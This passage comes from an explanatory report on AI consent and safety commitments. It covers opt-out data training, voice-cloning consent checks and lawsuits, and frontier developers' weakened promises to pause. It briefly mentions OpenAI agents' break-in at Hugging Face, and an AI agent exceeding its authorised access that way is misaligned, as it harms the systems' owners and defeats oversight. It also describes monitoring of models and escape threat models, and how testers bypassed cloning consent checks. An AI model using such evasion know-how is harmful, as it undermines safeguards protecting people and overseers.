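The practice partly held up. The board accepted that developers do not always have to ask people before using their data, but it did not approve any particular company's training.

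Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead with the training. It notified users, no longer required them to give reasons for objecting, and left out private messages and the accounts of under-18s. A German consumer association asked the higher regional court in Cologne to stop the training, which was due to begin on May 27. The court refused on May 23. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative, and it gave weight to the notice, the objection form, and users' ability to make their posts private. This was an urgent proceeding, so the court made only a preliminary assessment of the law.

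Meta's opt-out still has gaps. Someone who stopped using Facebook in 2015 may never have seen the notice, and users cannot object on behalf of friends who appear in their photos. The opt-out also gets Meta much more data than an opt-in would. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 German users, only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI. Noyb commissioned the survey while campaigning against Meta, but the result is unsurprising. Meta usually answers that models trained without European posts would understand European languages and culture less well. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why Meta could not ask users for permission.

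Meta gave users in the United States, where regulators had less power, no comparable way to object. In Brazil, it had begun training on users' data before the regulator banned the practice in July 2024. The regulator lifted the ban that August after Meta agreed to inform users more clearly and make objecting easier.

In 2024, X trained its chatbot, Grok, on Europeans' posts without notifying them. The setting that allowed this was on by default, and many users discovered it only in July. The Irish regulator went to court within weeks, and X agreed to delete the European data it had collected for Grok between May 7 and August 1 and to stop using it.

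### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Italy's regulator, the Garante, punished OpenAI for having no clear legal basis. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without an office in the EU, so each country's regulator could act on its own. In March 2023 a bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. It restored the service about a month later, after adding clearer notices and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

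In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Garante found that OpenAI had started training without first identifying a legal basis, had told people too little, and had not checked users' ages or reported the bug to the regulator.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's decision against OpenAI in March, holding that the Garante should have sent the case to the Irish regulator. When a company has an establishment in the EU, the regulator in that country leads on cross-border cases. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary in February 2024, while the Italian case was open. The Garante argued that OpenAI had committed its violations before then, but the judge held that the date of the final decision determined which regulator should lead.

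The judge never considered whether the training was lawful, so OpenAI's practice was neither vindicated nor punished. Any new case would fall to the Irish regulator. PPC Land (2026) cites noyb's claim that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on big American technology companies, though many of the companies were appealing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that AI training can be a legitimate interest, which would settle much of the dispute in developers' favour.

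### Promises to creators

Artists and writers also got promises that they could opt out, and the startup Spawning built a way to do it. In 2022 it launched Have I Been Trained, a website where artists could search for their work in LAION's image datasets and add it to a "Do Not Train" registry. Stability AI promised to honour the registry when it trained Stable Diffusion 3, and by March 2023 Spawning had recorded opt-outs for 80 million works. The registry was useful, but it listed web addresses, so a copy of a registered painting at another address could still be used for training. Stability also did not publish the model's training data, so artists could not check whether it had honoured their opt-outs.

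In 2023 OpenAI gave artists a form to keep their work out of future image generators, but they had to submit their images one at a time. In May 2024 it announced Media Manager, a tool that would recognise copyrighted text, images, audio and video and let owners decide whether OpenAI could train on them. OpenAI said the tool would be in place by 2025 but missed that date. A former employee told the news site TechCrunch that they could not remember anyone working on it.

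OpenAI still had not released Media Manager in September 2025, when it launched the video generator Sora 2. At first, it expected studios to object if they did not want their characters in users' videos. Within days, after an outcry, chief executive Sam Altman promised owners controls closer to opt-in. Individual illustrators, who have less influence than film studios, had been waiting for Media Manager for more than a year.

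### Conversations with chatbots

People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and debts, and most large developers now train on these conversations unless the user objects. Anthropic used to say that it did not train on consumers' chats by default. In August 2025 it asked users of its free and personal paid plans to choose, in a window where the switch was already set to allow training. It kept the chats of people who allowed this for up to five years, instead of 30 days. The change covered only new or resumed chats, so Anthropic did not use old chats that people had left under the earlier promise. Even so, it abandoned the norm of not training by default while rivals were learning from their users' chats.

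Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University compared the privacy policies of six American developers in 2025 and found that all six used chats for training by default. The table shows the position for personal accounts in late 2025.

| Chatbot | Trains on chats by default? | How to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes | Change a setting |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Switch preset to yes | Turn it off when asked, or later |
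| Gemini (Google) | Yes | Stop Google saving activity |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Yes, in most countries | Change a setting |
| Meta AI | Yes | Objection form in Europe, none in the US |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft generally do not train on their business customers' data unless the customer agrees. They can evidently run a chatbot on an opt-in basis when those customers have lawyers and could switch to a competitor.

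Changing the terms for existing users is riskier. In August 2023, users of the video-call company Zoom noticed that its new terms seemed to allow it to train AI on their calls. After a backlash, Zoom promised not to. In February 2024, the FTC warned companies that quietly rewriting a privacy policy to permit AI training could be unfair or deceptive.

### Which forms of consent regulators accepted

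The most detailed answer so far comes from Canada, where the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial ones published joint findings in May 2026 on the models behind the early ChatGPT. OpenAI had relied on implied consent, the idea that people can agree through their behaviour without saying so. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia regulators rejected this for scraped posts, because many contained sensitive details and few people expected a company to train on them. They also rejected it for users' chats, which needed express consent. Quebec's regulator added that chat training should have been off by default.

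The four regulators disagreed about whether the complaint was resolved. OpenAI had retired the old models, begun masking names and phone numbers in training data, and promised clearer notices. The federal Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada considered the complaint conditionally resolved, partly because the public now understands AI training better. Alberta and British Columbia held that their statutes still required a consent that OpenAI "has not obtained, and cannot obtain" for scraped data. Quebec also left its finding on consent unresolved. Alberta's position may not last, because a judge there had already ruled in 2025, in a case that Clearview brought, that the province's consent rule was too strict about public internet material and breached freedom of expression.

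The federal reasoning is practical, but if training becomes acceptable once people have learned to expect it, a company can help make its own training acceptable by continuing to do it.

Regulators in Ireland and Brazil, and the court in Cologne, let Meta use people's data on an opt-out basis once people could learn of the use and refuse easily. Those decisions covered public posts on a service that people had joined. Similar leniency is much less likely for face recognition, for which Illinois required written consent. Opt-out also did not protect X, which gave people too little chance to object before it used their data, or Everalbum, which broke its promises. A developer relying on opt-out should therefore announce the use well in advance, accept objections without requiring reasons, filter out sensitive details, and never apply new terms to data it collected under an old promise.

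The amounts companies paid did not closely match the seriousness of their conduct. Facebook, which had only suggested names for people in its own users' photos, paid $650 million because it had the money and Illinois residents could sue. Clearview identified strangers for the police but paid far less, because it had few assets and European regulators could not reach them.

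## Did consent rules for voice cloning hold up?

Companies that sell voice cloning usually tell customers to get the speaker's permission first, which is stricter than letting speakers opt out. Judges and legislators have since largely agreed that the speaker should decide. But most vendors only asked customers to promise they had permission, and one vendor itself allegedly misled speakers.

### How cloning and consent checks work

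Older speech software needed hours of recordings from one person. Current systems learn from thousands of voices, so they need little audio from the person they copy. The customer supplies a short clip, and a program turns it into numbers that describe how the speaker sounds, including pitch, accent and rhythm. The speech generator then uses those numbers to read any typed text aloud in a similar voice. Many services need only a few seconds of audio, according to NBC Miami, and anyone can take that from a TikTok or YouTube video.

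Cloning has good uses. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* mentions people who have lost the ability to speak and can communicate in their own voice again. A vendor that wants to allow this and keep out impostors has several checks to choose from:

- A ticked box. The customer declares that they have the right to use the voice. This stops only people who are unwilling to lie, though it helps the vendor blame the customer later.
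- A live recording. The customer must speak into a microphone instead of uploading a file. A microphone also picks up a loudspeaker, so someone can play an old clip into it.
- A spoken consent statement. The speaker reads out a set sentence, and the software checks the words and compares the voice with the sample. An impostor needs a recording of that person saying those exact words.
- A block on famous voices. The software compares each sample with a list of voices that nobody may copy. This does nothing for people who are not on the list.

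### The law before cloning software

In 1985 Ford's advertising agency wanted the singer Bette Midler for a car commercial, and her agent said no. The agency had a licence for the song, "Do You Want to Dance", so it hired one of Midler's former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. People who heard the commercial told Midler they thought she had sung it.

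In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that copyright did not protect Bette Midler's voice, but that advertisers commit a wrong under California law when they deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded her $400,000. In 1992 the same court upheld an award of more than $2 million to Tom Waits, whose singing an advertiser had imitated to sell corn chips.

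These cases concern the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their name, image or voice. It is mostly state law, and states disagree about whether it covers voices, protects people who are not famous, or continues after death. The rule in *Midler* protected only well-known professional singers, and only against deliberate imitation in advertising, so it is little help to a retired teacher whose voice a fraudster has copied.

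Copyright protects a particular recording but not the voice in it. The US Copyright Act expressly allows people to make a new recording that imitates the sounds of an old one, so a singer cannot use copyright to stop others from singing like her.

A cloning company that opened in 2020 therefore had some law to guide it. It was still unclear whether judges would extend a rule about human impersonators to software, and whether the rule protected only famous speakers.

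### ElevenLabs and the fake Biden call

ElevenLabs, now one of the best-known voice-cloning companies, opened its service to the public in January 2023. Within days, 4chan users had made fake recordings of celebrities reading racist and violent texts. ElevenLabs responded by limiting cloning to paying customers, whose payment details would make them easier to trace, and by releasing a tool that estimates whether a clip came from its software.

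Consent rules did not prevent the best-known misuse of a cloned voice. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with ElevenLabs' software. The magician said it took less than 20 minutes and cost $1.

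ElevenLabs suspended the account and then blocked the cloning of candidates in that year's American and British elections. It had introduced both of its main safeguards after a scandal, and each dealt with the kind of misuse that had just embarrassed the company. The block did not cover politicians in other countries or any private people.

Two other companies, Speechify and PlayHT, did less. Michigan Public (2024) reported in May on tests in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried to clone politicians' voices. Speechify banned cloning without consent but did not seem to enforce the ban, and PlayHT had no such policy. Every clip the group made with the two tools sounded plausible.

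### Voice Engine and Sky

By late 2022, OpenAI had developed Voice Engine, which could copy a voice from 15 seconds of audio. When it announced the model in March 2024, it chose to give access only to a small group of partners. They had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let their own users create voices. OpenAI argued that any wide release should include software to confirm that the speaker was knowingly taking part and a list of prominent voices that nobody could copy. It also advised banks to stop using voices as passwords.

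A year later OpenAI had still not released Voice Engine widely, so it kept to its own rule. This was probably a small sacrifice, because cloning was a minor product for OpenAI but the main business of ElevenLabs.

Seven weeks after the announcement, OpenAI was in a dispute about a different voice. In May 2024 it demonstrated a talking version of ChatGPT with a voice called Sky. Many listeners thought it sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI assistant in the film *Her*. Chief executive Sam Altman posted the single word "her" on the day of the demonstration. Johansson then revealed that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT and that she had refused. Two days before the demonstration, Altman had contacted her agent to ask her to reconsider.

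OpenAI withdrew Sky within a week. It said the voice was another actress's natural speaking voice. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had hired this actress months before Altman approached Johansson, and that its casting call had not asked for someone who sounded like Johansson.

No court ruled on the dispute, but as in *Midler*, a company asked a star, got a refusal and then used a similar voice. The important difference is that Ford's agency had told its singer to imitate Midler. If the Post's account is right, Johansson would have struggled to prove deliberate imitation, although Altman's post would have helped her. Sky would also have passed every consent check that OpenAI had recommended for Voice Engine, except perhaps the list of prominent voices, because the woman who recorded it had agreed, even though Johansson had not.

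### Testing the ticked box

The best-known test of vendors' safeguards is *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, which the non-profit Consumer Reports published in March 2025. The testers took existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee and tried to clone the voice with Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify.

ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify required customers only to tick a box or make a similar declaration before cloning a voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reports that the four had no technical way to confirm the speaker's consent or to limit customers to cloning their own voices. Resemble AI asked for a live recording, but testers got past this by playing a clip from a computer.

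Descript did best because it required a spoken consent statement. IT Brew reports that this was easy to bypass, while NBC Miami calls the statement difficult to falsify except with another cloning service. These accounts are similar in practice, because four of the other products would clone a voice for anyone who made a false declaration, and the clone could then read Descript's statement aloud. Weak checks at one vendor can therefore defeat a stronger check at another, unless the second vendor can detect cloned speech.

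The test was small, covered cheap or free products, and did not measure harm. Nobody knows how many scams use cloned voices. At least one vendor had a stronger check for a more expensive product. Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent* quotes ElevenLabs as saying that its professional version required a "voice CAPTCHA", but Proof News had tested the $5 version, which did not. In November 2026 customers could still get instant cloning on ElevenLabs' $6 plan, according to the software company Fora Soft. ElevenLabs has worked on detection instead, and in March 2025 it announced a partnership with Reality Defender, a company that identifies deepfakes (Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*).

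Consumer Reports does not appear to have repeated its test, and the closest follow-up covers only Speechify. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, worked with law students in Los Angeles to test the product and sent the results to the FTC and state attorneys general in July 2026. By then Speechify was asking customers to have the speaker read a script, but *Draft Complaint* (Consumer Federation of America, 2026) alleges that the software did not check that the speaker's words matched it. Customers could also skip the script by uploading a file and ticking a box.

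The testers cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had it repeat the New Hampshire message. They also had cloned and ready-made voices read scam scripts, including one in which a frightened grandchild asks for $5,000 in bail money. These are an advocacy group's allegations, and Speechify may dispute them. If they are accurate, Speechify had added a check that looked better than a ticked box but did not work. That may be worse than the box alone, because the check reassures honest customers.

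### The actors who sued Lovo

Lovo, one of the four companies that accepted a ticked box, also sold ready-made voices. Two New York voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued Lovo over two of those voices in May 2024. Judge J. Paul Oetken's ruling on Lovo's motion to dismiss, *Opinion and Order* (2025), recounts the actors' allegations.

In October 2019 an anonymous customer on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelancers, asked Sage to record some scripts. When Sage asked what they were for, the customer said they were "test scripts for radio ads" that nobody outside the company would hear, and paid her $400. The actors say this customer was Tom Lee, one of Lovo's founders. In May 2020 another anonymous customer, who turned out to be a Lovo employee, hired Lehrman to make recordings for "research purposes only". Lehrman asked for and got a guarantee that the scripts would have no other use,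 and earned $1,200.

In July 2023 Lehrman and Sage listened to an episode of the podcast *Deadline Strike Talk* and heard an artificial narrator who sounded just like Lehrman. Lovo was selling his voice under the name "Kyle Snow" and Sage's under the name "Sally Coleman". Kyle Snow was allegedly the software's default voice. Lovo had also played Sage's real recording next to the clone in a pitch to investors. When the actors' lawyers wrote to Lovo, it admitted making the characters from the Fiverr recordings but called its use "fully permissioned".

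Lovo relied on Fiverr's standard terms, which give buyers broad rights. But a separate paragraph on voice-overs excludes use in commercials unless the buyer pays extra, and Lovo conceded that it had not paid extra. Oetken also thought the promises in the messages could plausibly have narrowed Lovo's rights further. He ruled on each claim in July 2025.

| Claim | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
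| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages limited how Lovo could use the recordings |
| New York's publicity statute | Survived | A digital clone can count as a person's "voice" |
| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo promised customers commercial rights it may not have had |
| Copyright, playing Sage's recording in promotions | Survived | Lovo had copied the recording itself |
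| Copyright, training | Failed, with permission to refile | The actors had not explained how training works |
| Copyright, the cloned voices | Failed | Imitating a recording does not infringe |
| Federal trademark law | Failed | The voices were the service the actors sold, not a brand |
| Fraud | Failed | It mostly repeated the contract claim |
| Unjust enrichment and similar claims | Failed | The publicity statute replaces them |

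The publicity claim matters most to other vendors. New York's statute dates from 1903 and forbids using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that because the state had added a section on digital replicas of dead people in 2021, the living must have no such protection. Oetken disagreed. New York's highest court had held in 2018 that a computer-generated image could be a "portrait" under the same statute, so legislators had no need to add that protection for the living. Quoting *Midler*, he called the voice "one of the most palpable ways identity is manifested", and he did not require the actors to be celebrities.

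His reasons for rejecting the trademark claim show why judges are careful with voices. An actor who owned her voice as a trademark could sue a newcomer who happened to sound like her. The publicity statute mostly avoids this problem because it targets the taking of a particular person's identity.

Oetken also warned that customers who used the clones could be liable under the same statute, which made Lovo's promise of full commercial rights misleading. The actors had only a year to sue after the first use, but he let the claim proceed because the software could keep producing new recordings in their voices. A vendor that builds a clone without consent may therefore face new claims for as long as it sells the voice.

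The ruling binds no other court, and probably nobody will test it in this case. The actors refiled their training claim, and Lovo again asked the judge to dismiss it. On May 27, 2026, 20 days before the hearing, Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells what a company owns to pay its creditors. Lovo told the court in its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) that the filing automatically halted the lawsuit.

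Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). The liabilities figure can hardly include much for the actors' claims, since they sued on behalf of everyone whose voice Lovo used without permission, and Lovo had boasted of using "1000s of voices". If 1,000 people split the assets equally, each would get $245, less than Lovo paid Sage for the original recordings. Even that is optimistic, because the trustee's costs come first and the court's records list a "no-asset" case, according to Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy*. Although Lovo lost the most important arguments in July 2025, the actors are unlikely to recover much.

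### New laws on digital replicas

Eighteen days after the Biden call, in February 2024, the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), ruled that cloned voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 statute on automated calls. Such calls generally need consent from the person who receives them. Vendors ask for the speaker's consent, which doesn't meet this requirement, so an automated call in Biden's cloned voice could break the rule even if Biden had approved it.

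The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, not for cloning a voice. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. Neither the ruling nor the fine put any duty on ElevenLabs.

Tennessee went further with the ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024. It extended an older state law on names and likenesses to cover voices, including simulated ones, and it protects everyone, not only singers. It also allows suits against people who distribute a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce someone's voice or likeness without authorisation. A general cloning service can answer that most of its customers have permission, and use the boxes they ticked to say so as evidence. The boxes may protect the vendor in court while doing little for the person whose voice is cloned. Consumer Federation of America argues that Speechify violates the Act anyway, and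 a lawsuit over that claim would be a good test of this defence.

Illinois amended its right of publicity law to cover unauthorised digital replicas, meaning realistic computer-made imitations of a person, from January 2025. Companies that help someone else break the law are also liable, but only if they actually know what that person is doing. A vendor may therefore avoid liability by asking few questions, so the law gives vendors too little reason to check carefully.

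Illinois and New York also passed rules on performers' contracts. Broadly, a clause that lets a company replace a performer's work with a digital replica is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and no lawyer or union represented the performer. These rules require more than any vendor's check in the Consumer Reports test. Even Descript's spoken statement shows only that a person agreed to a clone, not what they thought it was for. Sage and Lehrman both asked about the intended use and, by their account, got false answers.

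In 2025, Denmark's government proposed a copyright bill that would give everyone the right to demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice from online platforms. Parody and satire would remain legal. The government planned for the change to take effect in March 2026. The bill would help people after a clone is published, whereas vendors' checks are supposed to stop the clone from being made.

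The US Congress has debated a similar right since 2023. In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the latest version of the NO FAKES Act, which would create a federal property right in a person's voice and likeness (McDermott's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). Online platforms would have to remove unlicensed replicas (Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). In mid-July the bill was awaiting action by the full Senate (Siler's *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*, 2026). If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A 2025 version would have let people sue the makers of a cloning tool only if the tool was designed mainly to copy particular people without permission, so most general services would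 not have been liable.

None of these measures requires a vendor to verify consent in any particular way. The FTC came closest in February 2024, when it proposed to ban companies from supplying tools that they know, or have reason to know, their customers are using for impersonation scams. Vendors would not have been able to avoid that rule by asking no questions. The FTC did not finish the rule, and Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* asked it to start work on it again.

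## Did voluntary promises about frontier AI risk hold up?

Unlike voice-cloning vendors, which mostly asked their customers to make promises, the developers of the most capable AI models made their own promises to governments and the public about severe risks, such as AI-assisted biological attacks and models that escape human control. They kept many of the easier promises but weakened the hardest one, which was to stop work on a model they could not make safe. California and New York have since passed laws that make developers publish a safety policy and follow it, but developers still decide how strict the policy is.

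### What developers promised

In July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They agreed to have staff and outsiders attack their models before release to find dangers, to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other, and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also agreed to reward outsiders who reported flaws, mark AI-made audio and images, publish their models' abilities and limits, research harms to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

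Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the first version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company could argue that a model that merely matched its rivals did not count. Nobody was responsible for checking compliance, and the companies said they would follow the commitments only until regulations on the same issues came into force.

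Developers then began writing frontier safety frameworks, published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability that would make a model too dangerous without stronger protection, and describe what the developer will do when a model reaches one.

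At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks by February 2025. Their most demanding promise was to define the point at which severe risks would be intolerable and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below it (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2026).

### From threshold to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how such promises are meant to work. It covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Each kind of ability has two thresholds, "High" for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier and "Critical" for models that could open new ones.

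1. Staff run automated tests that stand in for the dangerous ability, sometimes followed by deeper checks such as attacks by outside experts.
2. They send the results to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold.
3. If the model is High, staff must add safeguards before release and report on how well they work. If it is Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development and must halt development until it has them.
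4. The group makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leaders take the decision and can override the group.

OpenAI first faced the Critical threshold in August 2026, when it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that level for cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its newest models. It was still holding back its largest planned training run. It had also extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*. It now believed that Astra could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

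This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes make real sacrifices when a model nears a threshold. It is hard to credit the threshold alone, because OpenAI also cited its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face as a reason for slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework now that its models are reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023. The new version may well be better, since people writing in 2023 had to guess what such models would be like. But outsiders cannot rely on a limit that the company may redraw when a model reaches it.

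### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues did the most careful check of the 2023 promises. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and counted only evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies. They agreed on about 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The companies scored about 53% on average.

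| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell them. Companies did much worse on things that customers rarely ask about. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights, and eight scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information about risks with the government. Marking AI-made content got the highest average, 92%, but half the companies passed automatically because they made no audio or image models. The other half averaged 84%.

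A low score does not prove that a company broke a promise. The companies had promised to publish reports on their models, but not to publish their security arrangements. There are good reasons to keep some of those arrangements secret. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because the best scorers may have behaved the same way without them.

The companies' own accounts were more positive. In November 2024, Miller (2024) collected updates from the original signatories in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* They said they were testing models internally and externally before release, but none used the word "audit". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was less confident. She told a Senate committee that her time there showed "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

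### Late reports and missing frameworks

Several companies missed the Seoul deadline. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final one within three months, but didn't publish it until August 20. Two other signatories, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai (which signed under its old name, Zhipu AI), still had no framework in mid-2026.

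Some reports on new models were also late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later. Google had described the first release as experimental, but that August 60 British politicians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report six weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model, and the wording of the White House commitments arguably allowed that. When a report comes even a few weeks late, outsiders lose the chance to object before the public starts using the model.

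### The promise to pause

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine AI companies on evidence up to June 3, 2026. No company scored above a C+. The grades are partly a matter of opinion, and the institute organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so it is not a neutral judge. But its most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, which anyone can check against the companies' own documents.

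OpenAI now allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. It must first establish that this would not increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. The institute's reviewers thought Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks, and that Meta had also retreated from its commitments.

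Anthropic's change matters most because its policy was the template for the others. Under the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic kept the early parts of this policy reasonably well. In 2024 it listed its own small lapses, such as finishing one round of tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2025 it turned on its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, which include software that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, although it was not certain that its new model needed them. However, about a week earlier it had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the risks in question did not depend on such people stealing a model.

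In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the promise to pause regardless of what others did. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the announcement:

- The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
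- One company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND judged the highest level of security for model weights to be "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen".

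Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The other is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong protections, and Anthropic's own are weaker. It says it may also pause at other times.

The argument about competition is serious, because a pause by one company might do little but change who is in the lead. But competition was just as foreseeable in 2023, and earlier versions of the policy already reserved a right to loosen the requirements if others behaved recklessly. The argument is also weaker when several leading developers make it at once, since each is a competitor the others worry about. If they all promise to be as careful as their rivals, all of them may be careful or none may be, and the institute's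 reviewers feared a race to the bottom.

Anthropic abandoned its promise before it had to make the largest sacrifice. It can fairly reply that it told the public in advance, which is better than quietly breaking a promise once a dangerous model exists. It also didn't take the easier option of keeping the promise but defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could always meet them.

### What became law

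The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 computing operations. They must:

- publish a framework that describes their thresholds, safeguards and decision-making, and follow it
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including the results of risk assessments
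- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury
- avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance
- not punish employees who report serious dangers.

A company that changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to qualify. Fryc explains in *Incentives or Obligations?* that the law also requires companies to disclose how they use national and international standards, but does not require them to adopt any.

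The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice covers models that carry what the AI Act calls systemic risk. Signatories must set "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to go on developing, releasing or using a model. The Act's own duties are binding, so a company that doesn't sign must show another way of meeting them.

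| Subject | Earlier promise | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code, for signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one (Seoul) | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one | Write and follow one, and send it to the regulator |
| Outside testing | Yes (White House) | Disclose how far it was used | Disclose how far it was used | Usually required |
| Stopping if the risk is too high | Yes (Seoul) | Not required | Not required | Required |
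| Incidents | Share information about risks (White House) | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days |
| Largest penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |

In the United States, stopping remains voluntary, as does any particular level of security for model weights, the weakest area in the 2025 scores. SB 53 also doesn't cover dangerous models trained with computing power below its threshold, whereas OpenAI's own framework has no such cut-off.

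The largest developers now keep their legal duties and their voluntary promises in separate documents. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2026 OpenAI published a similar compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and said that its Preparedness Framework would still cover practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". This separation probably makes the voluntary documents harder to enforce, because a company that broke a promise found only in its voluntary document could argue that SB 53 did not apply.

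### Federal attempts to override state law

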